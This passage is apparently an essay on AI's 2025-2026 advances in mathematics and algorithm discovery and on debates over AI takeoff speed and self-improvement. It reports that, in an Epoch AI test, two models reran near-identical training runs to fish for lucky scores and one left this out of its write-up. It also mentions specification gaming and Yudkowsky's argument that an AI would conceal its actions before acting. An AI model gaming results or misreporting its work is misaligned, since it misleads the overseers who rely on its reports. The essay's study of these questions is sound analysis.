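The main danger would have been using the wrong training settings. One of the NeurIPS reviewers rebuilt the transformer and reported that a simple training method that works well for LSTMs seemed to fail on it. A laboratory that used its usual LSTM settings for both networks might have rejected the transformer.

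A steeper slope would also have been only a partial warning. It predicts how well a model will guess the next word, but in 2017 nobody knew which abilities would come with better guesses. The laboratory would have had to test other promising designs too. Each full series of sizes took Gundlach and colleagues about 12 hours of their three days, so each additional design would have added about a sixth to the test's running time, if the settings were right the first time.

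The method of fitting such curves was new, but researchers at Baidu, a Chinese technology company, had already published loss curves for several kinds of network in December 2017. In a January 2020 paper, Kaplan and colleagues compared LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and found that the transformers improved more as they grew. Four months later, OpenAI announced GPT-3, a transformer more than 100 times the size of GPT-2.

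## Mathematics and algorithms discovered by AI in 2025 and 2026

Five years after GPT-3, large language models began to produce new mathematics. In July 2025 they could solve most of the problems in a mathematics contest for teenagers, and in November 2026 one of them helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Between those dates, the public had plenty of evidence that AI was improving at mathematics, but almost none about which problem it would solve next.

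### Sixteen months of visible progress

In July 2025 several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school students. Few mathematicians had expected this so soon, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*. But the result was easy to discount because Olympiad problems have known answers and contestants spend about an hour and a half on each, while research takes months or years.

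Mathematicians next used AI on open problems, including those of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996. He left behind more than a thousand questions, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects on a website. In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University asked ChatGPT about one that looked too easy to be open, and it pointed him to a published solution. By February 2026 AI had helped to reclassify about 100 problems as solved, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* gives a total of 111 for the twenty months before September 2025, so the pace had risen more than fourfold. Most of AI's help was literature search, but in at least two cases a model wrote an original proof with little human input.

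Individual claims were unreliable. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, who had been testing models with his friend Liam Price, announced what they believed was the first Erdős problem that AI had solved entirely by itself. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in 1977. By January 4, the pair had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve a different problem, and this time nobody could find an earlier solution, so the Christmas mistake had been a poor reason to dismiss the models.

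First Proof, in February 2026, was a closer test of research ability. Eleven mathematicians took ten lemmas, smaller results that help to prove a theorem, from their own unpublished papers and gave everyone a week to prove them with AI. Howlett (2026) reports in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that OpenAI's model appeared to prove five and Google's six, although experts disagreed about one of Google's. Together, the two models solved up to eight, at least in part.

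The best public models had proved only two in the organisers' own tests, and outsiders who linked several models together proved one more. The companies may have had stronger unreleased models, better ways of combining them or undisclosed human help, though Google said it had used no human help. Whatever the reason, someone who judged AI by the public models would have underestimated it.

Benchmark scores rose as well. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems in four tiers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier in early 2026, and The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that the company's later model, Claude Fable 5, scored 88%.

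### What mathematicians expected

In March 2025, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who has tested AI models for years, bet Tamay Besiroglu, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, that by 2030 AI would not be able to write papers by itself that matched the best few of 2025, at a cost comparable to human experts. Besiroglu (2025), in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*, gives the standard as number theory good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, with at most $100,000 of computing per paper. Litt offered 3:1 odds, which makes sense only if he put AI's chances below 25%.

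Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quotes a February 2026 post in which Litt wrote, "I now expect to lose this bet." He thought he had misjudged even existing models.

| Date | What people expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Litt: less than a 25% chance of AI papers as good as the year's best by 2030 | In May 2026 Tim Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, said he would have recommended an AI proof to the *Annals* |
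| July 2025 | Litt: an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis is "obviously not" clearly on the horizon | Proof 16 months later |
| February 2026 | Scientific American: AI is nowhere near solving major open problems | Unit distance conjecture disproved three months later |
| April 2026 | Terence Tao: today's AIs are "nowhere near the Mount Everests of math" | Riemann hypothesis proved seven months later |

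These people knew the models well, and they hedged. In the July 2025 remarks reposted by Willison (2025), Litt said that some or all of the obstacles to AI research might disappear soon. Tao was describing the AI of the day. They saw the trend but misjudged its speed. Litt changed his mind three months before the unit distance result and nine months before the Riemann proof, so the public evidence was strong enough to be useful to someone willing to act on it.

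### Which problem would fall next

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A million points in a square grid, with neighbours one unit apart, give about 2 million such pairs. Shrinking the grid until five steps make one unit raises the total to nearly 6 million. Each point away from the edges then has 12 others one unit away, because 3² + 4² = 5² adds diagonal routes. Erdős used distances that occur in even more directions on the grid, and conjectured that no arrangement does much better. Specifically, he conjectured that for any fixed ε above zero, however small, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

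On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample to the conjecture. The model used algebraic number theory, a distant field that nobody had successfully applied to this problem. Quanta reports that mathematicians had generally believed the conjecture, so a survey of experts would have made a counterexample look less likely. People improved on the result within weeks. Four mathematicians, including Bloom, then used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products.

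Gowers's verdict suggests that AI had roughly reached the quality that Litt's bet requires 14 months after the bet was made, although the bet concerns number theory and limits the cost.

The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, concerns rules that use only polynomials to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. One such rule turns (x, y) into (x + y², y). A determinant calculated from the rule's derivatives measures how much the rule stretches tiny areas, and here it is 1 everywhere. Polynomials can also undo this rule by turning (u, v) back into (u − v², v). The conjecture was that polynomials can always undo a rule whose determinant is a constant other than zero.

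By July 2026 someone using Claude Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which also rules out the conjecture in all higher ones. To confirm a counterexample, you only have to calculate the determinant and find two different points that the map sends to the same place. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Tao noted that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. The conjecture was notorious for mistaken proofs, which shows that many people had tried to prove it.

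When most people who work on a conjecture believe it, few look hard for counterexamples, which may have left more for AI to find. The result about shapes with distant corners, which OpenAI released in November, was also a disproof, but three cases are too few to be sure.

On October 6 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. Anyone who had followed AI's work on the Erdős problems could reasonably have expected a stronger model to solve many problems from a longer list, though nobody could have named the 372 in advance.

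The Riemann hypothesis limits how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. For the roughly 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, it guarantees that the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the hypothesis on November 20. He guided the approach at first, but Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The argument descends from Stepanov's method, which was too old to help anyone predict when the proof would come.

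The exception is the fast algorithm for linear programming, also from November, because Natura's paper had told observers what to look for.

### Why old waiting times stopped helping

A conjecture's waiting time depends on how hard it is and on how many people try to settle it. If each serious attempt succeeds with probability p, and people make a attempts a year, then

chance of a solution within a year = 1 − (1 − p)^a

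If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, six attempts a year give a yearly chance of about 0.6%, the rate that AI Impacts found for conjectures. With 600 attempts a year, the chance is 45%. A forecast based on past waiting times would then be badly wrong, even though the problem hasn't become any easier.

Many Erdős problems had received little attention, because solving an obscure one rarely led to a publication. Even specialists often had no time for problems they cared about. In 1983 Yurii Nesterov devised a faster method for finding the lowest point of a function, but he could not prove that the method always settles at that point. Ernest Ryu of UCLA had tried to prove it a few times. In October 2025 he tried again with ChatGPT, keeping the correct parts of its failed proofs and feeding them back in. He proved a simpler version after about 12 hours' work over three days, and the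 full result a few days later.

Companies can also try a whole list at once:

| Date | Who | Problems tried | Result | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Google DeepMind | 700 | 4 new solutions | 0.6% |
| May 2026 | Google DeepMind | 353 | 9 solutions | 2.5% |
| October 2026 | OpenAI | About 4,000 | 372 solutions or partial results | 9% |

The shares are not strictly comparable because DeepMind's May list included only problems that somebody had already written in formal logic, and OpenAI's total counts partial progress. DeepMind's January sweep also found nine forgotten solutions, which are not in the table.

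The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but a model that fails on a problem once is likely to fail again for the same reason. A single sweep therefore finds most of the solutions the model can produce, and repeating it adds little until a better model is released. New results should come in batches, soon after new models are released. In 2026, the release of a stronger model was probably a better warning than anything in a particular problem's history.

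### Algorithms that a computer can score

In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system for discovering algorithms. Gemini, the company's language model, writes programs for a task, and a computer scores them. The system then alters the best ones and repeats the process.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 tables of numbers with 48 multiplications, if the calculation may use complex numbers. The usual method for two 2 × 2 tables takes 8 multiplications, and in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to use 7. A 4 × 4 table can be treated as a 2 × 2 table of 2 × 2 tables, so applying Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49.

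Splitting large tables into blocks repeatedly compounds the saving. For tables with 4,096 (4⁶) rows, the new method needs (48/49)⁶, or 88%, of Strassen's multiplications. The work grows as about N^2.79 instead of N^2.81, where N is the number of rows. This is a small improvement on a 56-year-old record. In 2022, DeepMind's earlier system AlphaTensor had already provided public evidence that machine search could beat Strassen's count, by finding a method that uses 47 multiplications in a special kind of arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

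DeepMind also reported that AlphaEvolve had sped up one of the calculations used to train Gemini by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. The calculation therefore took up only about 5% of training time, which is the most that any speedup of it could have saved.

Tao and three colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It improved slightly on the best known result for 23, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other 8. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the four, thought an expert could have matched any one of these results in a few months, while AlphaEvolve took a day or two. AlphaEvolve surprised another group, which had asked it to maximize a quantity connected with ways of shuffling cards. The program it wrote revealed large hypercubes in a structure that mathematicians had studied for decades. Geordie Williamson, a member of that group, said the pattern had been sitting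 "for 50 years in front of our nose".

Later systems extended this approach to the software that trains and runs AI. In January 2026, TTT-Discover, which keeps training a model while it works on a problem, made a component of the protein-structure program AlphaFold over 15% faster than the best human versions. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* reports that the experts who set the task found its strategy "similar to the current best humans, but executed better".

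The same essay separates shallow improvements, which adjust an existing method, from deep ones, which add an idea. Its examples of deep improvements in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible come from people. One is Muon, which cut training time by 21%.

*Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a similar contest for image recognition. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 made mostly shallow changes, and much of their gain came from shortening the training schedule. Claude Fable added innovations to a stronger existing solution that the other two could not improve.

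### Asking AI to invent a training method

Speeding up known code is easier than inventing a better way to train a model. Epoch AI tested whether models could do the latter (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to find a method as good as SDPO, a recent human technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper, and each had 3,000 hours on graphics chips and no internet access.

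Sol's method produced 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. It also slowed training, and at equal running time its share fell to 15%. Sol seems to have copied earlier techniques it had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, while Sol left them out of its own.

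Two newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra partly rebuilt SDPO and scored highest, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up. Neither matched the original, so the models had trouble both thinking of a good idea and implementing it. The study used only one human technique, and another could have been easier or harder.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The papers' own authors graded the work.

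In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked models for research proposals based on literature up to 2025, then compared more than 90,000 proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad direction of human research but fell far behind on specific approaches.

AI does much better when someone else sets the problem and supplies a score. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments on eight AI research tasks. Each model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate coding agent ran them every time. The 24 human experts worked under the same conditions, with up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip. If the best expert needs 40 hours to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2.

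Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 over the best human attempt, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The best models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a run with a human expert.

The quality of the final results, ignoring how long they took, doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no such acceleration. Recent models have therefore become much faster at matching what a good researcher can achieve, while the quality of their final results has risen more steadily.

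Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas. None of the 540 final submissions from models contained a structural component that was missing from the published literature. None of the human submissions did either, so the lack of new components was not specific to AI. The experts mostly combined existing components (72% of their work) or tuned known recipes (20%).

The tasks suit AI in other ways. They all run on a single chip, and scoring usually takes under ten minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by about half. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance.

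### Why a proof is easier to test than a training method

The Riemann proof was written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community certified it the next day. By contrast, reviewers took months to find the error in Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

When a computer can easily check a model's answers, the model can be wrong most of the time and still be useful. If one proof in a thousand is right, the computer can discard the other 999. Ordinary written proofs can't easily be checked this way, and First Proof's organisers found them hard to judge. Retraction Watch reports that OpenAI withdrew three of its October manuscripts within a day because of a sign error. Only about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project, a group that promotes computer-checked mathematics.

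Checking a training method requires an experiment. At $2.50 an hour, the price Jaffe and Sherburn use for an H100, Epoch AI's figure of 3,000 chip-hours per model would come to $7,500. A thousand attempts of that size would cost $7.5 million. By comparison, DeepMind's May sweep of Erdős problems cost a few hundred dollars per problem.

Two runs of the same training method can also give different scores, which is why searching for a lucky run worked. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the strongest human experts measured this variation at the start and ignored any gain smaller than it, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

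A model that could predict results accurately would need fewer experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn had models forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments from their study. They compared these forecasts with a naive guess that each score would be the same as the last one. The best models closed about half the gap between the naive guess's error and the lowest error that random variation allows. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap by October 2030.

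That would save compute on small experiments, but their results can still be misleading when a method's value depends on scale, as the transformer's did. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* lists limited compute as one of the bottlenecks that could slow AI progress even if agents overcome their lack of creativity and judgement.

The distinction depends on how easily a result can be checked, so some AI research belongs in the same group as proofs. A faster version of a known calculation has to give the same answers in less time, and a computer can test that in minutes. AlphaEvolve made this kind of improvement to Gemini's training.

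## Whether the comparison with mathematics holds for AI takeoff

Some AI research resembles mathematics in being easy to check. There is a long-running dispute, particularly between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, over whether AI as a whole will advance as mathematics and algorithms have. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects a sudden jump. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects very fast but continuous progress. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the gradual view back to the economist Robin Hanson in 2008. Christiano revived it in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, which he and Yudkowsky debated in 2021.

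### The argument for a jump

The argument has three premises:

1. Some insights are indivisible, so having most of one brings little of the benefit.
2. Intelligence depends on only a few such insights.
3. The compute that a new insight needs already exists, so the insight can take effect at once.

Yudkowsky accepts that every breakthrough has precursors, but he denies that a precursor with 95% of the ideas must have even 10% of the effect. The Wright brothers' prototypes were not slower aeroplanes, and he knows of no earlier currency that had all but one of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions. The first nuclear reactor was almost able to sustain a chain reaction an hour before it did so.

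A small, smooth improvement in a reactor can abruptly change what it does, because a reactor that almost sustains a chain reaction behaves very differently from one that does. If each neutron releases 0.9 others on average, one neutron leads to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 in total. At 0.99 the total is 100, and at 1 or above it has no limit.

The main evidence that intelligence depends on few insights is human evolution. Chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that people have, but they have never developed technology such as nuclear power. Natural selection favored relatively few genetic changes that helped our ancestors do things such as chip hand axes and outwit rivals, and the resulting brain could also learn physics.

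Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, the first commercially successful product based on it. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that most of this time was spent scaling up compute, and that companies have now done that scaling. If someone invents a new kind of AI in 2030, any leading company willing to bet on it could therefore quickly train a model the size of a human brain.

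### A new paradigm that needs little compute

Steven Byrnes studies how to make brain-like AI safe. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that language models will never become superintelligent but that a different learning algorithm will, using far less compute than companies use today. His evidence that such an algorithm exists is the human cortex, which he regards as roughly one learning method repeated across 100 million similar units. The method's design has to fit in the genome, so it can't be very complicated.

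He guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch, using at most a thousandth of the compute GPT-4 needed. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOPs, and ten H100 chips running at full speed could do a thousandth of that in about three weeks. Tens of thousands of groups could afford this.

He also expects the last stage to be short, with 0 to 30 person-years of research and at most two calendar years between the first version that anyone finds impressive and superintelligence. "AI 2027" estimates that the same stretch would take millions of person-years of research.

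The difference comes from how the systems learn. Language models become useful early by imitating human writing. Byrnes's system would have to work everything out for itself, so most of the difficulty would come before it could do anything useful, and until then it would look like a minor research topic.

Byrnes concedes that technologies with huge profit potential rarely arrive suddenly when they could have arrived years earlier. But he points to the Riemann hypothesis, which was still open in 2025 despite a $1 million prize. He argues that its proof could still be simple, and that a simple theory of intelligence might be just as hard to find.

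About 17 months later, AI helped to prove the hypothesis, using an argument derived from a method of the late 1960s. This supports Byrnes's view that a useful idea can go unexploited for decades. But it also supports his opponents, because the proof came soon after AI companies started working on hard mathematics.

The same proof counts against another of his predictions, that language models would remain research tools comparable to a search engine. If they can do original research, they may find the new paradigm themselves, although the models that Epoch AI tested in October 2026 could not match even one recent training method devised by humans. Byrnes says he isn't sure it would matter who found the paradigm, because he is concerned about what happens afterwards.

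He put its arrival at "probably 5–25 years" away, while stressing that nobody knows. Astral Codex Ten uses a rule of thumb called Lindy's law, by which something that hasn't happened for a years has this chance of not happening for another t:

a ÷ (a + t)

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an equally important idea within three years and a 50% chance within nine. A forecast based on a single waiting time is very weak, but it shows that needing a new paradigm doesn't imply we have decades.

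### Why weaker versions might come first

Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world economic output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, so even his slow takeoff would transform the economy. Yudkowsky expects growth to stay near 5% until AI kills everyone almost at once.

Christiano's main reason is that developers try to make AI useful. Before they have an extremely powerful system, they should have a slightly worse one, which they will also put to work. He thinks chimpanzees are a misleading comparison because evolution never selected them for usefulness. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, from AI Impacts, where Grace did her research on discontinuities, adds that people may have succeeded less because their individual brains are better than because language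 lets them share discoveries.

Yudkowsky answers that evolution still found a small change with very wide effects, whatever it was selecting for, so AI researchers could find one too. That is a good reason to think such changes exist, but it doesn't show that researchers will find one before weaker methods have changed the world.

He also doubts that economic output would reveal the weaker systems. In 2021 he noted that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day and that the rest of the wait was bureaucratic, so an AI that did it in an hour would barely affect output. If he is right, output is a poor warning sign, though tests of the AI itself could still show progress.

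A comment under Byrnes's essay applies Christiano's reasoning to brain-like AI. The commenter expects the first versions to be inefficient. More than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody should be able to use a much larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research. Developers could also make an early version useful sooner by combining it with language models or training it partly by imitation.

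Byrnes replies that gradual progress requires an ingredient that improves slowly, and he can't see what it would be. The commenter suggests the efficiency of the algorithm. An early version might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime. At the threefold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for language models, closing that gap would take about six years. In a note added in July 2026, Byrnes says that such long series of improvements come from language models' dependence on data and compute, and wouldn't occur in his paradigm.

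They also disagree about games. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go, took a lot of work to reach skilled human level, and Byrnes says it then needed very little more to pass everyone. The commenter estimates that this last stretch took 30 to 300 times as much compute, and points out that game programs took many years to get through the human range. But he concedes that scaling up could be fast if the data centres built for language models were available. The dispute therefore depends partly on how much spare compute would be available for the new method.

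### Whether money leaves fewer gains unclaimed

If an easy, valuable improvement existed in a well-funded field, somebody would probably have made it already. Christiano thinks large jumps are rare even where few people work and little money is at stake. His examples include convex optimization, the wider family that linear programming belongs to, and algorithms for networks. He says people usually find a fairly good method quickly, and progress is slow after that.

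He guesses that about 10% of progress on problems people care about comes from big jumps, measured on a log scale. If a field improves a millionfold, jumps would account for a factor of 4 and smoother gains for a factor of 250,000. He adds that his knowledge of algorithms isn't deep.

The fast Fourier transform is a difficult case for Christiano because it brought a large jump in speed. But it also fits his point about funding, because hardly anyone was paid to look for it. The worst-case jumps that Sherry and Thompson counted are a weaker objection, because Christiano already makes an exception for cases in which an older method worked well in practice and lacked only a guarantee.

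The person debating Christiano offered sorting as a counterexample, then mostly conceded. Ideas may arrive suddenly, but turning them into performance takes money, work and more ideas. The concession didn't cover the early period, when people go from no method to a fairly good one. Byrnes thinks brain-like AI is still in that period, so Christiano's examples can't rule out Byrnes's scenario.

Funding also has to reach the right ideas. An Astral Codex Ten essay predicts that companies will avoid the risk of new paradigms as long as language models keep improving with scale. Alternatives could then remain little explored despite billions of dollars in funding, much as the success of the simplex method discouraged people from trying barrier methods on linear programs. The essay still predicts a smooth outcome, because if language models stall, companies will spend a few months trying proposals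 they already have, and progress will resume from where it stopped.

AI Impacts starts from the low base rate of large jumps and asks why AI should be an exception. It finds the usual answers weak:

- **Intelligence may be one simple algorithm.** People have invented many simple things, and few of them caused a jump.
- **Developers can copy AI cheaply.** They can copy any software cheaply. A new audio player spreads to millions of machines, but it replaces one that was only slightly worse.
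- **A new kind of technology can start at a high level.** The first aeroplane was about 40 feet wide, with no smaller ones before it, but nobody cared about width. If AI suddenly transformed the economy, broader measures that people already track, such as the profit from a given amount of resources, would jump too.

The last reply shows that a jump would be unusual and where it would appear, but not that it can't happen. Nuclear weapons made a jump equal to thousands of years of progress at the earlier rate, on a measure governments cared about. They came from a new physical process, and Byrnes expects a similar kind of change in AI. The base rate is still a good starting point, because he hasn't shown that his algorithm exists in the form he describes or that it would need so little further work.

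### How AI differs from a theorem

An AI system can be a useful product when it is only partly successful, whereas an incomplete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem leaves the theorem unproved. Progress on famous theorems therefore looks more abrupt than progress in AI usually is. Some progress in mathematics is also gradual. For example, mathematicians improved the bound on prime gaps in stages.

Gradual improvement in AI can also produce sudden changes in what people can do with it. Suppose a job has 100 steps, and a mistake at any step ruins it:

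| Success rate at each step | Chance of finishing the job |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

A rise of five percentage points in success on single steps can turn a system that is useless for finishing whole jobs into a reliable one, so how sudden the change looks depends on which is measured. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about deception, arguing that an AI has a reason to wait while it can hide only 95% of what it is doing and a reason to act once it can hide all of it.

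Another difference is that AI research needs experiments. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 pretraining innovations used in two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute the experiments in each original paper took.

| Innovation | Compute used (FLOPs) | Speed of the hardware (trillion FLOPs a second) |
|---|---|---|
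| Transformer, 2017 | 4 × 10^19 | 85 |
| ZeRO, a way to spread training over many chips, 2020 | Negligible | 50,000 |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to calculate attention, 2022 | 6 × 10^20 | 2,540 |

One H100 at full speed could repeat all the transformer experiments in about 11 hours. Half of the 36 innovations needed no more compute than training GPT-2, and half needed no more hardware than eight H100s. A quarter used almost no compute, because they did the same calculation more efficiently and researchers didn't have to train a model to confirm the result. But some of these, like ZeRO, needed a lot of hardware for a short time.

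These figures support the argument that a small group could make a big discovery, but they leave out much of the resources required. Barnett didn't count failed experiments, earlier work or later tests at scale, and he had no access to methods that companies keep secret. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs and the other 90% for experiments.

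Compute requirements are also rising. Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the amount grew about 2.5 times a year, far faster than chips became cheaper. If that continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will take 10^24 FLOPs, 25,000 times as much as the transformer. Pencil-and-paper mathematics has no similar growing requirement, so Zhang's solitary proof about prime gaps is a poor model for most recent progress in language models, though it may still be a good model for an algorithm that needs as little compute as the one Byrnes describes.

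### When AI improves its own research

The largest difference from mathematics is that a better AI can help to build the next one. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this feedback would make progress accelerate by itself, without more people or chips. They measure capability on an index from Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks, and they estimate how one more point on the index leads to others:

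1. The extra point raises research effort by some fraction, r.
2. Research effort raises algorithmic efficiency by about the same fraction, since both have roughly tripled each year.
3. Each 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index.

One point therefore produces about 6.5 × r more points. Progress accelerates by itself if that number exceeds 1, which requires r to be above about 15%.

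To estimate r, they use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude had made them four times as productive. The company's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was probably close to zero. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9% per point, so each point would produce only about 0.6 of another point.

The arithmetic is the same as for the reactor. When r is 0.6, the effect of each gain dies away, and when r is above 1, it keeps growing, so AI research could cross a threshold even if r rises smoothly. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gain, which would make 9% too high. But they also think r has been increasing, and they have almost no direct evidence of its size.

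Crossing the threshold wouldn't cause an instant jump. AI Impacts points out that each step would be only a little faster than the last, though the sequence could soon look like a jump to outsiders. It adds that feedback loops are common and very rarely come to dominate anything. That is a fair starting assumption, but we now have measurements of the loop in AI research, and they are better evidence than the general record.

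Acceleration could also be brief. Suppose training has two necessary parts that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that part 100 times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 50.5, which makes training almost twice as efficient. After that, the other part limits further gains. AI is better at improving things that are easy to check, so the bottlenecks are likely to be parts that are hard to check.

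### A better algorithm may have to wait for compute

The usual model of capability is algorithm quality multiplied by training compute, or A × T, which leaves out scale-dependent gains like the transformer's. To show what such gains could mean for takeoff, Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case:

capability = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. Algorithm quality counts only up to the amount of compute available to exploit it, so capability can't exceed T².

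Suppose that a breakthrough raises A from 2 to 30:

| Training compute, T | Capability when A = 2 | Capability when A = 30 | Advantage of the new algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 1.5 times |
| 6 | 12 | 36 | 3 times |
| 10 | 20 | 100 | 5 times |
| 30 | 60 | 900 | 15 times |
| 60 | 120 | 1,800 | 15 times |

A laboratory with 3 units of compute gets a fifteenfold better algorithm, but its capability rises only from 6 to 9. It gets the full advantage only after its compute has grown tenfold. Training compute has been growing four to five times a year, so that would take about a year and a half. People outside the laboratory would see rapid but gradual progress, even though the algorithm was discovered in a single day.

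If the laboratory already has 30 units, however, capability jumps from 60 to 900 at once. The same formula produces a gradual rise or a jump, depending on whether compute or algorithms are scarce when the idea arrives. Developers had little compute in 2017, so the transformer's benefits came slowly. They have far more now, so a jump from a similar discovery is more plausible.

The formula is less useful against Byrnes, because he denies that his algorithm would need much compute. The formula also matters for AI that improves itself on a fixed stock of chips, because once A passes T, better algorithms bring no further gains until the AI or its owners get more compute.

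But Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation for why recent algorithms work best at large scale. Companies were buying more and more chips, so researchers looked for methods that would use them. They had little reason to look for methods that only help at a scale nobody could reach, and no way to test them. Economists call this directed technical change. If they are right, the ceiling at T² reflects what researchers chose to work on, and people or AI systems with fixed compute could look for methods that get more out of small training runs.

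University laboratories already do this to some extent. Barnett likewise expects researchers who are short of compute to run smaller experiments, abandon unpromising ones sooner and look for methods that suit small models. If they succeeded, a shortage of chips would slow a takeoff by less than the formula implies.

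## Whether labs or governments could see a breakthrough coming

A government that wants warning of the next breakthrough like the transformer has to pick it out from thousands of ideas that will fail. Breakthroughs are so rare that even with a very good signal, most alarms will be false.

Here is an invented example. Researchers are pursuing 10,000 lines of research, and 5 of them will become breakthroughs. An analyst has a signal that appears in 80% of future breakthroughs and in only 2% of the rest:

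| | Future breakthroughs | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal appears | 4 | about 200 | about 204 |
| No signal | 1 | about 9,795 | about 9,796 |

The signal is 40 times as common among future breakthroughs as elsewhere, but only 4 of the 204 alarms (about 2%) are correct, and one breakthrough comes without an alarm.

A 2% chance can still be worth acting on. At those odds, an action is worthwhile if its downside is less than about a fiftieth of the harm it would prevent if the alarm is real. Reading a paper closely or repeating its main experiment easily meets that standard, but stopping a company's training runs for six months might not.

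The analyst can also run a second check on the 204 alarms. If it is as accurate as the first, it keeps about 3 of the real alarms and 4 of the false ones, and the chance that a remaining alarm is real rises to 44%. But this works only if the two checks make different mistakes. A burst of citations and a crowded conference talk both reflect popularity, so an analyst who has seen one learns little from the other.

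### Designs that were expected to replace the others

AI research has produced false alarms, some from very good sources. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the three researchers behind AlexNet, proposed capsule networks with Sara Sabour and Nicholas Frosst in 2017. An ordinary image network can mistake a jumble of eyes, nose and mouth for a face, because it keeps little record of how the parts fit together. A capsule is a small group of artificial neurons that records whether a part is present and how it is positioned, so the network can check whether the parts fit together.

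Capsules did very well on handwritten digits, especially overlapping ones. On a harder set of small photographs they had an error rate of 10.6%, about the same as the first ordinary networks tested on it. Paul Barham and Michael Isard of Google argued in 2019 that chips and software built for existing networks ran capsules badly. Hardware may therefore explain part of the disappointment, as it did with barrier methods. In 2026 capsules are still a minor research topic.

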